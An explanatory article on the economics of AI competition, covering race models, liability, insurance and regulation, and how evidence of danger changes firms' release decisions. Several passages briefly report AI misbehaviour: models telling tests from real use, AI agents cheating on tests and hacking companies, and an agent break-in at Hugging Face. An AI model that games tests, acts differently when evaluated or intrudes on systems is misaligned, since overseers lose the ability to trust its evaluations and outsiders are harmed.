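# Competitive pressure and warnings of risk in commercial AI: when evidence of danger slows deployment and when it does not

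## What do firms decide when they release or adopt AI, and what counts as a warning?

Competitive pressure in commercial artificial intelligence (AI) is the push from rivals to build, release or buy AI systems sooner than a company otherwise would. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train large general-purpose models that write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. They sell access to other businesses, which use the models to answer customers, write software or handle paperwork. Both the developers and these businesses can gain by moving early, and both have heard warnings of dangers ranging from bad chatbot advice to systems that people can no longer control. Makers of leaded petrol, cigarettes and ozone-destroying chemicals also had to weigh sales against scientists' warnings, and some of those warnings took decades longer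 than others to change what companies sold.

### The developer's decision and the business user's

A developer, meaning a company that trains AI models and sells access to them, decides when to train a model, how long to test it and when to deploy it. Deployment includes both release to customers and use in the developer's own work. Internal use often comes first, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. The report puts the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that delays a release waits longer for a return on that money and may lose market share to a less cautious rival.

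A business user, meaning a company that buys AI for its own operations, makes a smaller and usually more reversible choice. It decides whether to adopt AI, for which tasks, and with how much checking. It gives up cost savings by waiting, but it can try the system in one department and withdraw it.

The two also stand differently towards accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses the example of competing travel agencies that put an AI chatbot on customer service. A customer asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. In outline, the profits in the model are:

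- Developer: access fees − cost of running the model − spending on safety
- Travel agency: sales − production costs − cost of accidents − access fee − spending on safety

Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, because the developer does not fully control how its customers adapt and use the model. The developer chooses its safety spending first, and the agencies then bargain over fees, add their own safety training, and compete for customers. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because fewer accidents lower an agency's costs and let it take business from rivals. The developer may spend too little, because its fees return only part of the value its safety work creates. Competition therefore does not always reduce safety, but the result covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce,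 and Tsoy leaves out catastrophes.

### Externality, first-mover advantage and hazard

An externality is the part of a harm or benefit that falls on others rather than on the firm that causes it. For example, when someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a real person without consent, the victim bears the harm and the generator's maker may lose nothing.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. Such harm also distorts how much AI other businesses deploy. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm that fears a security breach may deploy less AI than it would without that risk, and still deploy more than society would want, because outsiders bear part of the loss. A business that checks its AI carefully also produces precedents, tools and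 safety knowledge that others can use, but it pays the whole cost of the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives from this a chronic shortage of checking wherever liability is imperfect.

A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain a firm gets from entering a market before its rivals. For instance, an office may keep the first coding assistant it adopts even after a better one appears, because its staff would have to learn a new tool. Early entrants can also secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers have advantages too. They can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clear, and some of the studies the paper cites find that these benefits often outweigh the leader's. The paper's own analysis assumes, as a pessimistic case, that the first-mover advantage is at least moderate. Where the advantage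 is weak, a firm loses little by waiting, and even a modest warning might be enough to delay a release.

Hazard is the rate at which a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, a constant hazard of 2 percent a year leaves about an 82 percent chance of avoiding disaster for ten years (e^(−0.02 × 10) ≈ 0.82).

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends on D, the distance by which the most advanced firm's capabilities exceed what safety research and institutions can handle:

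- λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0
- λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0, where φ never falls as D grows

Each of the two firms can race, advancing capabilities at full speed regardless of safety work, or pace, advancing no faster than safety work allows. If a firm's capabilities are already ahead of its safety work, pausing does not immediately remove the danger, which continues until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits, even if one held back. A developer thinking only of itself considers its own losses but ignores its competitor's, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats this as the race's central externality.

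### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A earns 8 by racing and 6 by pacing. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and nothing by pacing. A earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and earn 2 each, although each would earn 6 if both paced.

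The game can also include a disaster. If at least one firm races, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, which halves the expected payoffs in every cell except the one where both pace.

**Coordination game**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by matching B. Each firm would pace if it were sure that the other would, but mutual racing is also stable, since a firm that paces alone still gets nothing. Game theorists call this coordination game a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues set out a general form of the calculation that shows how much assurance a firm needs. Let p be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing is worth 6p to A and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), so A paces if p is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 6p + 2, which is more than 6p at every value of p, so A races however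 much it trusts B. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes one in four.

Which of the two tables describes AI depends on what a lab would do if it were certain that its rivals had slowed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) chooses the prisoner's dilemma because any lab that slows alone risks defeat, but slowing alone is the worst outcome in both tables. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, leaves the question open for the same reason, since it describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing unilaterally.

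Researchers disagree about whether racing is in a competitor's self-interest. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on game theory, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, which is mainly about powerful nations, deny that racing is in anyone's self-interest because they think its risks are larger and its prize smaller than its advocates suppose. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also model states, and their results support each view under different conditions. When two rivals are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. As they come to see losing control of AI as more harmful, there can be conditions in which both would stop if each trusted the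 other.

A race between firms is not always a prisoner's dilemma, which requires that both players do better when both show restraint than when both race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that fails this condition in any single round, because two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Restraint is therefore better for both only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. Whether firms face a dilemma thus depends partly on their estimate of the danger, and a warning is an attempt to change that estimate.

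### Four kinds of warning

A warning is a public or internal statement, a test result or an incident that gives reason to think a technology is more dangerous than people had assumed. The weakest kind is a theoretical argument, because anyone who doubts a premise can set it aside. One example is instrumental convergence, the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses this thesis to argue that the winner of a race would face the same danger as the losers.

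A statement by experts carries more weight because the signatories know the field and risk their reputations by signing. In 2023, two months after an open letter called for a six-month pause, Time reported that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. However, hundreds of signatories may all be relying on the same argument.

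A test result is a warning based on something observed. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The strongest kind of warning is a real incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers one such incident, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

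The ranking is rough, and an alarming test result can outweigh a trivial incident. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The strongest warnings also tend to come last. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee the harm. By the time the harm is plain, the technology has become part of how people live and work, and changing it is slow and expensive.

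Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and repairing a fault after deployment disrupts everyone who relies on the model. The switching costs that reward a first mover also help make late corrections expensive.

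Testing before release is one way to avoid the dilemma, since it can produce evidence while a system is still easy to change. Collingridge's remedy was to proceed in small, flexible steps and learn from mistakes before they became serious. A business can do this fairly easily by trying a system in one department first. It is harder for a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because it cannot recall the copies.

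### How a warning reaches a firm's decision

A developer's managers and staff usually see evidence of danger before outsiders do, so managers can act on internal test results early. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Staff can refuse work, resign or go public. In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that they were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking.

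Customers can pay less for a product they think is unsafe, or not buy it. But they need to know how safe it is, and Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of complex models can judge that. Investors can sell their shares or withhold new money, but they may also push for speed. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so shareholders have a lot to lose from a slowdown.

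Insurers mainly influence businesses that use AI, by raising the price of cover or refusing it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude various kinds of harm caused by generative AI from commercial liability policies. Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use these clauses, but it is not yet known how many will use them. A business without cover has to bear any loss itself, so it has a reason to be careful. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objected to broad exclusions because they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

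Courts can turn an externality into a cost by making a firm pay for harm to outsiders. They have trouble doing this when a developer, an application builder and a business user share responsibility, or when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be no one left to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore proposes that developers post capital in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not harm follows.

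Governments can require tests, delay a release or forbid it. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, called that summer's reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". Legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. But a law can bind all competitors, so a firm that slows down need not fall behind. Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues explain this in much the same way, saying that regulation, liability and customers have together set a minimum standard.

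## When would a firm without rivals hold a risky product back?

A firm without rivals can delay a product and still find its customers waiting. It loses only the profit it would have made in the meantime, and it weighs that profit against the part of a possible disaster that it would have to pay for. It releases now if

gain from releasing a year early > probability of disaster × harm × share of the harm the firm bears

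Suppose releasing a year early earns the firm 10 and gives its customers benefits worth 10 more than they pay. A disaster would do harm of 1,000, of which the firm would bear 20 percent, or 200. The firm therefore waits only if the probability of disaster is above 5 percent (10/200). Waiting is better for society if the probability is above 2 percent (20/1,000), because the total gain from early release is 20 and all of the harm counts.

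| Estimated probability of disaster | Firm: gain 10, expected loss | Society: gain 20, expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2, release | 10, release |
| 4% | 8, release | 40, wait |
| 6% | 12, wait | 60, wait |

A warning that raises the estimated risk from 1 to 4 percent therefore makes release a bad choice for society but not for the firm. The managers may believe the warning completely and still release the product, because it remains profitable for them at 4 percent.

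A firm that had to pay for all the harm would be too cautious. It would wait at any probability above 1 percent, and so hold back some products that society wants, because it does not receive the customers' benefit of 10. The firm's threshold matches society's when the firm bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit, which here is half. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives this condition for a single developer.

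### Why the firm's share is small

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they put into it but not their other property. A firm with assets of 200 cannot pay for harm of 1,000, and this alone would produce the 20 percent in the example. If the possible harm grew to 10,000, the firm would still lose only 200, so its threshold would stay at 5 percent while society's fell to 0.2 percent. So once the harm exceeds a firm's assets, a warning gives the firm a further financial reason to wait only if it shows that the disaster is more likely than people thought, not just that it would be worse.

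Some harm is also hard to measure or to trace to one company. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives this as a reason why making firms pay for harm after it happens deters them too little. If a court could link the disaster to the firm only half the time, the firm's expected payment for a disaster would drop from 200 to 100, and it would release the product whenever the probability of disaster was below 10 percent.

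Customers who cannot judge a product's safety put little pressure on the firm to wait. Guerreiro and colleagues model users who overlook a product's harms to them, such as memory weakened by constant reliance on it. These users still pay the full price, so the gap between what the developer wants and what society wants widens.

### When waiting is worth its cost

The rule so far assumes that a year's delay removes the danger. Usually a delay only gives testers a year to look for it. Suppose that, if the product has a dangerous fault, they would find it with probability q, and the firm could then repair it before release. Waiting now avoids only that fraction of the expected harm:

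- The firm waits if p × q × 200 > 10.
- Society wants it to wait if p × q × 1,000 > 20.

If testers had a four-in-five chance of finding the fault, the thresholds would rise slightly, to 6.25 percent for the firm and 2.5 percent for society. If they had a one-in-four chance, the thresholds would be 20 and 8 percent, and a 4 percent risk would no longer justify a year's delay even for society. If they could find nothing, delay would bring losses and no benefit, and the choice would be between releasing the product and abandoning it.

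The decision also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A firm that can withdraw a product and repair the damage can sell it while testing continues. Waiting is therefore most valuable when tests can reveal a danger whose effects would be permanent. It has little value when the danger appears only in use and the firm can easily reverse the release.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the case for going slowly. Their economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. People learn simply by watching time pass. Let μ be the estimated probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ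 the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. As long as nothing happens, the estimate falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year. μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch once this year's extra output exceeds the product of the chance of disaster this year, the chance of being stuck, and the resulting loss. The single-firm rule is the same except that it leaves out the chance of being stuck.

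In the example, each sector has a 50 percent chance of being stuck, with damage of one to five times its output. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year. If the new one grows at 2.6 percent, then on these figures even the least harmful sector should wait about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it grows at 3.8 percent, the first switch comes after about 9 years but the last after almost 60. Faster growth delays full adoption because it raises the damage a stuck sector would suffer and makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. When damage is small relative to output, faster growth speeds adoption up instead.

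Firms in this model switch too early, because each applies the same condition but counts only its own part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax delays every sector but cannot change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most harmful sectors until it has proved relatively safe.

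Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the source of the evidence and often reaches the opposite advice. In this model nobody learns about a harm until people use the AI. There are two periods, and a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, chooses how widely to adopt in each. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in one period, d the damage if the AI is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. If the planner can withdraw the AI, immediate full adoption is worth

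b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected net benefit in the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if the AI turns out to be safe. With b = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could not learn from use would adopt only if μ were below 10 percent. A planner who can learn from use should adopt if μ is below about 17 percent. When μ is between 10 and 17 percent, this means accepting an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the AI is safe.

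Gans compares four cases with a world where nobody can learn. An optimist here is a planner who expects, on present evidence, that the AI will do more good than harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| Source of evidence | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Laboratory tests or time | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists make no change |

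Acemoglu and Lensman's advice belongs in the bottom right cell. They defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early use might teach something, which would justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for things like drugs and building materials, but less well where the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a school cannot easily learn from a laboratory test whether students who use a chatbot will lose the motivation to study.

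Both papers also assume that harm is proportional to use, which matters more for catastrophes. Under this assumption, a trial on 1 percent of users puts only 1 percent of the harm at stake. That is roughly right for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but wrong for a model that could help a single malicious customer make a pathogen, because that customer may be among the first hundred. The argument for learning from use is therefore much stronger for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as job losses and misinformation, than for a disaster that a small trial could set off.

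### Why a tax fails when developers and regulators disagree

A Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm a firm does to others, could close the gap between the firm's threshold and society's, but Guerreiro and colleagues show why it may not work when developers are more optimistic than regulators about the danger.

In the running example, suppose the regulator puts the probability of disaster at 4 percent and the developer puts it at 0.5 percent. The developer is legally liable for all the harm it causes and has enough money to pay. It expects to pay 5 and earn 10, so it releases the product, although the regulator expects harm of 40 and a benefit of 20. If the developer had shared the regulator's estimate, it would have expected to pay 40 under the same law and would have held the product back.

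The regulator could instead use its own estimate to charge the developer in advance. But the right charge also depends on the developer's beliefs, because they affect how widely it will test the product, and the regulator cannot observe them. If asked about its beliefs, a developer would gain by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is, because pessimists pay less. And if every developer pays the same rate for each licence it sells, the more optimistic ones test on too many people and the less optimistic ones on too few.

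Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator limit quantity in two stages. The regulator first either permits a full release or caps the number of people on whom the developer may test. After seeing the test results, it either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The cap works whatever the developer privately believes, and it works under limited liability because it does not depend on anyone's ability to pay. An earlier version of the paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recommended mandatory testing combined with liability. The new version gives the final decision to the regulator.

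The case against taxes applies only to a constant charge per licence. The paper acknowledges that a tax could achieve the same result as the cap if it confiscated all the revenue of any developer that departed from the regulator's plan, but such a tax is in effect a prohibition. A more serious limitation is that the paper measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if it is the regulator who has misjudged the danger, the policy puts that mistake into practice.

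In this model, a developer will test without being ordered to if it would suffer enough of the harm itself, but one that would suffer none releases to everybody at once. The paper's real-world example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

Irreversibility has a different effect in Guerreiro and colleagues' model than in Acemoglu and Lensman's. If a release cannot be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues drop the testing stage, and the regulator either permits the product or forbids it. The results differ, again, because the evidence comes from different sources. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives with time, so waiting before an irreversible step is useful. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it comes from releasing the product to users, which is itself the irreversible step.

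### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves firms and learning aside and considers how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for growth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by g = 10 percent a year, and each year of using it brings a probability δ of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Society should keep using the AI as long as

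δ × v ≤ g

At a risk of 1 percent a year, the left side is 6 percent and the AI is worth using. At 2 percent it is 12 percent, and society should not start using it. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but they show that a small change in the estimated risk can reverse the right decision, and nobody can estimate that risk precisely.

If society does start, v rises as people grow richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra income loses its value. At a risk of 1 percent a year, Jones finds:

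| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When risk aversion is above 1, money can raise well-being only up to a limit. In the second model, which has a single risk at the start, a society with risk aversion of 2 would accept a 4.9 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent growth, and only 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth would rise to 29 percent, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra income does.

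Jones finds that faster growth makes a given risk more acceptable, while Acemoglu and Lensman find that it calls for slower adoption when the damage would be large. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology and that society can learn by waiting. Jones assumes that the risk is the same at every growth rate and cannot be reduced, but concedes that it may be best to delay until people have made the risk as low as they can, and only then apply these calculations.

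*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* addresses that missing step. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. That could justify spending 5 percent of national output each year to reduce the danger. The case for rushing is weaker still if, as Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, large gains have to wait until AI can do nearly every task in a chain of production, while a bad actor can do great damage by breaking one link.

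These calculations use the preferences of a whole society, but a developer's managers make the decision. AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, as Jones pointed out in a 2024 article from Stanford's business school, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* If so, a developer might take a risk that most people would refuse, even if it bore all the harm and agreed with them about the odds.

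## How does competition change that decision?

The firm in the running example gains 10 by releasing a year early and would lose 200 in a disaster. With no rival, it waits if the probability of disaster is above 5 percent. If a rival will release this year whatever the firm does, some customers will start with the rival's product and stay with it, so waiting costs the firm another 15 in later profit. Releasing now is then worth 25, and the firm waits only if the probability is above 12.5 percent (25/200).

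If the 15 only moves from one firm to the other, society gains nothing, so its threshold stays at 2 percent. A warning that raises the estimated risk from 1 to 6 percent would stop the firm if it were alone, but with a rival the firm releases anyway.

This calculation assumes that a firm avoids the loss of 200 by waiting. That is roughly true of lawsuits over its own product, but not of a disaster that would ruin every firm. If the rival's product is just as dangerous, and a disaster would cost the firm 200 whoever caused it, waiting saves the firm nothing, so it releases however likely a disaster is. Economists who model AI races reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about how much harm a firm can avoid by waiting.

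### More rivals, less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model that much of this work cites. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a certain level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take, knowing that precautions will slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the winner's precautions. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each would dislike another team winning.

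Teams may also take fewer precautions when they know one another's positions. A team that cannot see its rivals may keep some precautions in the hope that it is well ahead. Once it learns that a rival is close behind, it knows it must drop those precautions to stay in front. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar point about monitoring. A competitor can concentrate on safety if it has proof that its rival is years from deployment, but it may rush to deploy if it has proof that the rival is nearly ready.

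*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

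When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out of the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

When every firm gets more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. It also becomes safer if the number of firms is below the same critical number, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if the number is above it. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated market.

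Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all may be better off. This gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since an industry-wide rule would relieve the pressure on each firm to cut safety.

### Why uncertainty does not make racers wait

In the standard theory of investment, a firm facing a costly, irreversible and very uncertain project should often wait, because it may learn that the project would fail. AI development fits this description, yet competitors hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains this by changing the theory's assumption about who bears the loss. Its model has two states as players, but the algebra applies equally well to firms.

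Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss to each player if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out of the comparison. A player therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Deployment has a positive expected value for that player only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, and for the two players together only if it exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. With invented figures of I = 18 and π = 0.9, the thresholds are:

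| Loss to each player (D) | Player deploys to beat its rival | Deployment pays for that player | Deployment pays for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | V above 20 | V above 40 | V above 60 |
| 1,800 | V above 20 | V above 220 | V above 420 |

The paper calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A warning that a disaster would be ten times worse widens this region but does not delay anyone's deployment. A warning that disaster is more likely has a small effect, because an unsafe system earns its owner nothing. If the chance of failure rose from 10 to 40 percent, the first threshold would rise from 20 to 30.

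A warning can even lead a player to deploy sooner if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 90 percent and the rival's at 85 percent. Letting the rival go first would add 5 percent of D to its expected loss. With D at 180, this added loss lowers its threshold from 20 to 10. With D at 360, it deploys at any value of V.

These results assume that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once. They leave out the case where both wait, the only one in which restraint would prevent the disaster. The prize also matters, since the first threshold would double to 40 if the second player to deploy could still keep a quarter of the market, as a second firm often can.

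The solution to the puzzle is also incomplete. The paper compares payoffs at a single moment and does not calculate what a player would gain by waiting to see how V develops. It explains why a shared catastrophe adds no reason to wait, but not why ordinary doubts about whether AI will pay off fail to cause delay. In a 2002 model by Weeds, which the paper cites, such doubts can outweigh the fear of being beaten and make both rivals hold back.

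### When each firm waits for the other

In the model of Choi and colleagues, holding back does protect a firm, because each firm pays only for harm from its own product. As the previous section explained, a single developer releases when society would want it to if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit, but two competing firms can both meet that condition and still release too early.

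The model has two periods. A firm can release its product in the first, or test it and decide in the second whether to release it. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays for the damage and withdraws it. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other firm enters.

Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it 9, and testing always finds the fault. A single firm would wait if the probability of a fault exceeded 10 percent. The table shows what two firms do, assuming the periods count equally and the correlation between the two products' faults is 0.5.

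| Market share an early firm keeps | Both release early | Either outcome is possible | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | below 10.8% | 10.8–11.7% | above 11.7% |
| 70% | below 11.7% | 11.7–13.2% | above 13.2% |
| 90% | below 13.2% | 13.2–16.2% | above 16.2% |

When the probability is above 10 percent, the firms would earn more in total if both waited. In the first column they release anyway, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. In the middle column, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this range to fear of missing out. A firm that releases alongside its rival bears only half of the expected early loss, because the two share the market, and it avoids starting the second period behind.

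If early firms keep 90 percent of the market, evidence that raises the probability of a fault from 12 to 17 percent leads both firms to wait instead of racing to deploy. The race is harder to stop when the two products are built alike, because it is then more likely that both will be safe and compete in the second period, which makes a head start more valuable.

Competition can also make firms release too late when testing is unreliable and their products are very similar. A firm then learns most about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. Each hopes the other will go first, so both may hold back even though they would gain jointly from a release. If the first-mover advantage stays the same while the danger rises, firms at first release too early, then release early too rarely, and finally reach a level of risk at which neither would release early even if they cooperated.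 But waiting for a rival to take the risk is attractive only if the rival alone would suffer when something goes wrong, because waiting offers no protection from a catastrophe that would hit both.

### How much would a common rule slow the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. The inputs are illustrative, so the results are a scenario, not a forecast.

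The scenario covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a lab that advances slowly is better prepared when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

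A lab accepts another month of delay if the delay lowers the total hazard by enough. For a racing lab, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)w

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and w is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and w at one half, the parts are:

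- Discounting, because later profits are worth less: 0.25 percent a month
- The share of the added hazard that falls on the other labs: 0.5 percent
- The contest for the prize: 7.5 percent

Together they come to about 8.3 percent a month. Labs choosing a common pace would require only 0.25 percent, because the prize goes to one of them at any speed and they count all of the hazard. The consequences are large:

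| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

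Most of the common rule's effect comes from years in which capability research nearly stops. With a one-year delay, the probability of catastrophe is still almost one half.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize depends on the order in which the two causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the original gap. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including the prize. If racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's share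 is 69 percent when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, with an average of 44.

One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut the share of their computing used for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what binding all three labs would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down in response, but Gan finds that they do not always do so. If the prize is small compared with what every lab earns whether or not it wins, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

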